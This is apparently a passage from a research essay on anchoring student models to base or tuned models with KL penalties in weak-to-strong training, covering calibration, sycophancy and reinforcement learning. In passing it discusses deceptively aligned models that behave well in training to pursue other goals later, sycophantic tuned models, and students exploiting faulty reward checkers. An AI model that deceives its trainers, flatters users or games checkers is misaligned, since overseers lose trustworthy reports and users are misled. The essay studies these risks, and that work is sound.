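Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a weak supervisor is right on 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the supervisor is right 63% of the time. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 and the weak label gives that answer 0.2, averaging the two gives 0.45, which correctly favours the supervisor's answer. If the model is overconfident and gives its answer 0.99, the average is about 0.6, which favours the model's answer. Overconfidence distorts a KL penalty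 in the same way, because the penalty depends on the anchor's confidence, not its accuracy.

Good calibration on average isn't enough, because a model could be calibrated over a whole exam and still be confidently wrong about one misconception. Encouragingly, Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed the options. Larger models also didn't do worse than smaller ones in this format.

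### How tuning changes calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the tuned model's matched it much less well. Tuning had hardly changed the model's knowledge, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six newer pairs of models on MMLU. Their calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

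| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

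Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had about the calibration error it would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the tuning itself, which added 13.1 points on average when the tuned models were given the same plain prompt as the base models. Formatting the prompt as a chat added another 2.7 points.

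*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces calibration and some kinds of tuning destroy it. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of yes-or-no questions but right on only 60%. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should make a correction this simple, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

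Training for reward has no such effect. If answer A is right 60% of the time and B the other 40%, a model that gives them in those proportions is right 52% of the time. One that always gives A is right 60% of the time, so reward pushes the model towards certainty. Benchmark scoring can add to this pressure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

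Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation on open-ended questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. The base version of one Mistral model and the version fine-tuned on example replies were both better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences between replies.

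Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even in base models. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but the sampled answers often disagreed, so the model appeared underconfident. An anchor built from such samples would be too weak.

This theory has the same limitation as the argument that pretraining gives the best available prior. It predicts calibration against the answers that appear in text like the training data, and those answers are not always true.

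### Repairing a tuned model's confidence

Poor calibration doesn't rule out a tuned anchor, because a trainer may be able to correct the calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned with RLHF became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a simple temperature adjustment, which divides the model's log odds by a fixed number and leaves its preferred answer unchanged. A temperature of 2.5, for instance, turns 99% confidence into 86%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning aimed at calibration can also improve it significantly while maintaining performance.

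Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which may not exist under weak supervision. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as the reference instead. An earlier method compared the base and tuned models only on questions where they agreed, because matching their confidence where they disagree can make the tuned model underconfident. *SupportCal* keeps the disagreements but weights each one by the support it gets from the base model and other pretrained models. On medical and maths questions, this gave a lower average calibration error than the earlier method for nearly all the models tested. A trainer could use this to build an anchor that takes its answers from the tuned model and its confidence from the base model.

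Another option is to ask the tuned model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that the probabilities ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated in words were much better calibrated than the ones they assigned to answers internally. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were still worse calibrated than base models when asked directly.

The tuned models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, on average, when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. Even when the prompt presented the answers as the user's, the models' confidence in four competing options added up to well over 100%. A trainer who wants a soft target from a tuned model should probably present each option as the user's suggestion and rescale the confidences to sum to 1.

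### Does one stated probability capture what a model believes?

A single stated probability is a useful anchor only if it reflects how the model would answer related questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked a model about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

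They then inferred one number per case, the model's "belief", from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

log odds of acting = a + b × log odds of the belief

with b positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time.

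In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers, where predictive power is accuracy above chance. For example, if the inferred belief ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 87%, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. Weak models had a much lower share, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was framed differently, for instance as a bet.

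So one question may be enough to get a usable anchor from a strong model, but not from a weak one. However, this only tests consistency, so a model that firmly believed a myth would pass. Smolin and Wilder also compared models of different capability, and did not test base models against tuned ones.

A single stated probability is less dependable when the model reasons before giving it. When two of the models did this, about half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. Averaging over several attempts would give a steadier anchor.

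### Fewer popular falsehoods, more agreement with the user

Tuning often makes models more truthful. InstructGPT repeated fewer of the popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA than GPT-3 and made up facts less often. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of that gain may not carry over to other misconceptions. Still, if the weak labels reflect common myths, a tuned anchor looks more likely to correct them.

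Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, usually gets worse with tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in three model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The base model had the lowest sycophancy score in every family, though base models still often gave up right answers for wrong ones. Fine-tuning on example replies generally caused the largest increase. Training on preferences added little or nothing in most cases, though it raised Tülu 3's score by 7.2 points.

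This makes it hard to find a good compromise between the two versions. A model fine-tuned on example replies but not on preferences may keep most of its calibration, but it has probably already picked up much of the sycophancy.

Researchers disagree about how sycophantic base models are. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce it. How sycophantic a base model is may depend on the type of pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that distinguishes deferring to an opinion in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer when someone merely challenges it. In that work, abandoning correct answers was largely absent from base models and appeared after tuning.

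Sycophancy is a particular problem for an anchor because human supervisors may reward it. In one set of human preference data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Suppose a supervisor picks a flattering but worse reply in 20 of 100 comparisons. If the base model prefers the better reply in 10 of those and the tuned model in only 4, each could correct at most that many labels. Anchoring to the tuned model would then leave more of the supervisor's bias in place.

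### The assumption that base models are not deceptive

Burns and colleagues had another reason for working with base models. Their plan for aligning superhuman AI assumes that base models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, and therefore won't be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. If an anchor were deceptive, a KL penalty could preserve the deception along with the model's knowledge, and good calibration on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the deception. Burns and colleagues say researchers need to validate the assumption about base models.

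The assumption is easiest to accept for a model trained only on human writing. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably includes many conversations with AI assistants and a lot of other text written by models. A recent base model may therefore have already learned how assistants behave, including their tendency to agree with users.

Developers also add specialized data before official tuning begins. OpenAI put part of the training set for GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, into GPT-4's pretraining data. In SmolLM3, most of the increase in sycophancy came during "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* also cites evidence that activation directions linked to sycophancy and other traits appear during pretraining and can still steer the model after tuning. A model labelled "base" may still have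 been trained on assistant behaviour, so anyone choosing an anchor should check its training data.

### What a direct comparison would need

Existing weak-to-strong experiments are hard to compare on this question. Burns and colleagues used only base models as students, while the pirate-talk tests and the KL penalty tests on harmful answers used tuned models as anchors. The tasks, labels and training methods also differed.

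A fair comparison would train the same student twice on the same weak labels, once with the base model's predictions blended in and once with the tuned model's. It should also match the two anchors' average confidence, because otherwise the tuned model would influence the student more just by being more confident. It should report results separately for popular misconceptions, where the tuned anchor would probably do better, and for questions where people reward answers that agree with them, where the base anchor probably would.

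## Can anchoring help on tasks beyond human knowledge?

An anchor can preserve only what the model learned in pretraining. This may include answers that no person knows, because the pretraining data can contain patterns that nobody has noticed. But if finding an answer takes new reasoning or search, the anchor has no answer to preserve, and keeping the model close to its pretrained beliefs could make the answer harder to find.

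What an anchor can offer therefore depends on where the answer would come from:

| Where the answer is | Example | What an anchor can preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Other people know it, but this supervisor doesn't | A non-specialist labels questions about drug interactions | What experts wrote, along with common errors |
| Nobody has written it, but the pretraining data imply it | Guessing who wrote a text from its style | Patterns the model has learned, if a prompt or probe can draw them out |
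| Someone has to discover it | Proving an open conjecture | Background knowledge and skills, but not the answer |

Most weak-to-strong experiments use questions whose answers people already know. They show that a student can outperform a supervisor who knows less than other people do, but they are weaker evidence that a student can do so on questions nobody can answer.

### When the data imply an answer nobody has written

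Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM (the search for labels that a model can predict from one another), tested it on a task that people do badly. The task was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Guessing would score 50%. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, scored 60% on 100 test pairs. They scored 53.8% on 48 training pairs, which isn't clearly better than guessing with so few pairs.

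Llama models fine-tuned on labels from other sources did much better on the test set:

| Source of the training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The blog authors' own reports of their gender | 80.5% |
| ICM, using only the pretrained model | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, taking the majority of ten answers | 77.0% |

Commercial post-training did not fully draw out this ability. Chat models with that training scored lower than ICM when asked directly, and so did the pretrained model when its prompt included the human labels.

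A model could learn these differences in style from a large collection of text by authors who mention their gender, even if nobody had described the differences. However, Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data, which may have included some of these blogs with their authors' profiles.

An anchor would have to be very strong to protect this knowledge from the human labels. Suppose the model gives the right author a probability of 0.8 and the label names the wrong one. An even blend with a hard label would lower the target for the right author to 0.4, so the student would train towards the wrong answer. Bayes' rule, assuming the labels are 53.8% accurate, would lower the probability only to 0.77. The trainer needs to know how accurate the labels are, which could be measured here because the authors had reported their gender. On a question nobody can answer, it would be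 much harder to tell whether to trust the model or the people more.

The test in which AlexNet supervised DINO is cleaner, because DINO's pretraining uses no class labels. It teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Burns and colleagues trained probes on two DINO networks, and both beat AlexNet's 56.6% accuracy:

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
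|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The stronger network gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Better pretraining gave it more knowledge, and the weak labels left more of that knowledge unused.

A KL penalty on the students' category predictions would have been useless here, because DINO starts with no such predictions. Freezing the network preserved its knowledge instead. People can easily name most of these objects, so the result doesn't show that a student can go beyond human knowledge.

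### From easy chess puzzles to hard ones

Sometimes people can answer the easy questions in a field but not the hard ones. Burns and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. Each puzzle has a rating based on how well people solve it, and they varied the cutoff for an easy puzzle from 800 to 1300.

Average accuracy rose, and it often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But it didn't improve on the hardest puzzles, where the models sometimes did slightly worse than zero-shot.

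An anchor to the zero-shot predictions might have prevented the small losses on the hardest puzzles. It could not have taken the models past what they had learned in pretraining, and a strong anchor would have given up some of the gains on easier puzzles. The ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model, because a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and because each rating covers the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to predict only the first.

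The team found more encouraging results on text tasks, where they defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well on the full test set, although adding harder questions to the training data generally helped.

Another way to handle a large gap between supervisor and student is to train intermediate models. When a very weak model supervised a much stronger one on chess, PGR was close to zero. Burns and colleagues then put two models of intermediate size between them, and each model labelled puzzles for the next larger one. This "bootstrapping" raised PGR considerably for the largest students. It helped only a little on text tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning hadn't got worse as the gap grew.

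### Why these tests may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues warn that human answers may have leaked into their models' pretraining data, for example through online forums. This would make the models' zero-shot predictions look like better anchors than they would be on questions nobody has answered. Future models may instead learn things through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning that nobody stated in their training data, and this knowledge could be harder to elicit.

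"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that future models may imitate people easily. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people say, but it didn't teach the GPT-4-family students to predict what a smaller model would say. A student trained on human labels could therefore become a human simulator more easily than these experiments suggest.

Neither of the two tests of latent knowledge combined hidden knowledge with confident, predictable human errors, the situation where an anchor would matter most. DINO had not seen human answers, but it also had no practice at imitating AlexNet. The gender experiment used real human labels, but they were so close to random that they contained little for a student to imitate.

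### When the answer has to be discovered

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the answers it already gives. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Trainers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, so research on this method gives direct evidence on whether an anchor limits new abilities.

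In theory, anchoring can help on these tasks. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With a penalty of β × KL(student‖pretrained), the best possible student multiplies the pretrained model's odds of success by exp(1/β). If the pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best student solves it 96% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 13% of the time with β = 0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if the starting model assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, the penalty makes that answer impossible to reach.

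Developers of reasoning models usually set β much lower, often at 0.001 or less, but the penalty adds up over a long solution. If a new style of reasoning adds 0.05 to the KL divergence at each of 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the total is 500. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, or half the reward for a correct answer.

Several teams dropped the penalty in 2025. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and its academic partners, argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its system scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier training of the same base model. But the team also made several other changes and did not test the effect of removing the penalty separately.

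Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, tested the effect of a KL penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty in the reward, with it in the loss, and without it. The model trained without the penalty had the best average score on three maths and science benchmarks. Dropping the penalty didn't seem to reduce general knowledge, at least in their 32-billion-parameter model. That model, trained without the penalty, scored 84.9% on the broad exam MMLU, up from 83.3% for its base model.

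*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an anchoring penalty with β = 0.001 pulled the model almost all the way back to its reference in the second stage of training, and that the model's AIME score stopped improving. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists other successful systems that dropped the penalty. It also lists two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and still improved substantially.

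Some of the harm may have come from how trainers calculated the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the common method of putting an estimate called K3 directly in the loss pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every corrected version did better. The Skywork experiment used K3 in the loss, so its results may overstate the harm from anchoring. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used a corrected estimate and still reported that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The best penalty strength varied by subject.

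Other teams needed a penalty to keep training stable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, the model without a penalty learned faster at first but later got worse, while the model with one kept improving and did better on general benchmarks.

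The largest of these experiments, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also kept a penalty at first. It trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning and tested its design choices on a 104-billion-parameter version. Without a penalty, the smaller model's reward crashed. The cause was at least partly numerical. One program generated the solutions and another updated the model, and small differences between the probabilities they calculated grew until training failed.

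This penalty did little to preserve pretrained beliefs, because Tang and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so they would have replaced it seven times by step 2,800. A penalty with a moving reference limits how fast a model changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the pretrained model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends similar resets because a fixed reference can eventually nearly stop learning. In their second stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues removed the penalty to allow more exploration, and accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 88.1% to 92.5%.

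As a compromise, *expo* (2026) proposes loosening the anchor when the model is failing on a batch of problems and tightening it when the model is succeeding. This requires an accurate measure of success, which weak labels don't provide. If a student learned its supervisor's errors, it would appear to be succeeding, and the method would tighten the anchor for the wrong reason.

Removing an anchor doesn't produce discoveries by itself, because training can reward only the solutions the model writes. In 64 attempts, a solution with a one in 1,000 chance per attempt turns up about 6% of the time. One with a one in a billion chance will almost never appear, with or without an anchor. *SAGE* (2026) cites growing evidence that this kind of training mostly strengthens ways of reasoning the model already had, and argues that loosening the anchor doesn't solve the problem of exploration.

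Tang and colleagues think that an early phase of discovery is followed by a longer phase of refinement. But they describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which suggests that the model already had some of the ability. If so, many apparent discoveries may resemble the gender task, where the model had learned the pattern in pretraining and needed a way to use it.

Trainers who want a model to keep old knowledge while it learns new reasoning can continue training it on "midtraining" text (used between pretraining and later tuning) instead of using a KL penalty. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared this approach with three strengths of penalty during reinforcement learning on maths. The extra text made the model better than its base version at predicting other text of the same kind, without a large loss in maths performance. The penalties did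 not give the full benefit, which makes sense because a penalty can discourage forgetting but contains no new information.

### Why mathematics doesn't settle the question

AI systems have now proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so training and search can go beyond human knowledge. But these successes don't show whether to anchor a student that learns from weak labels. In maths, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or check each step of a formal proof. The result is close to a true label, so the trainer doesn't need weak labels and there are few labelling errors. Experiments on such tasks can measure how much an anchor hinders learning, but they show little of its main benefit, which is to protect the student from labelling errors.

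The same arithmetic applies to mistakes when the supervisor is weak. Suppose the supervisor rewards a wrong but convincing argument that the pretrained model would write once in 1,000 attempts. The stronger penalty (β = 0.2) would hold back this error just as it would hold back a discovery.

The penalty doesn't depend on which of these cases applies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with faulty checkers, proves that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty can guarantee that the student rarely exploits the checker only if the starting model rarely does so and the student stays close to that model. If the starting model already tends to give the convincing wrong answer, staying close to it doesn't prevent the student from giving that answer too.

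The teams that dropped the penalty chose tasks whose answers could be checked reliably. *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number that a program could easily compare with the correct one. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their simple checker couldn't score them reliably. For harder problems, Tang and colleagues used a language model as the judge but also gave it a reference answer.

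As Wen and colleagues point out, most tasks have no such check. A program can't readily determine whether a research plan is promising or whether a new policy will work. One substitute is to reward a model for being confident in its own answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models trained this way tended to collapse, for example into ever shorter replies. A KL penalty slowed the decline only moderately, and it gave the model no new evidence about which answers were right.

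Failures are also harder to notice when people can't check the answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a model to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. Nobody could test such a detector on real cases with known answers, so it might appear to work until it failed catastrophically. Similarly, if an anchored student disagreed with its human supervisors, they would have no direct way to tell whether it had kept knowledge they lacked or a mistake from pretraining.
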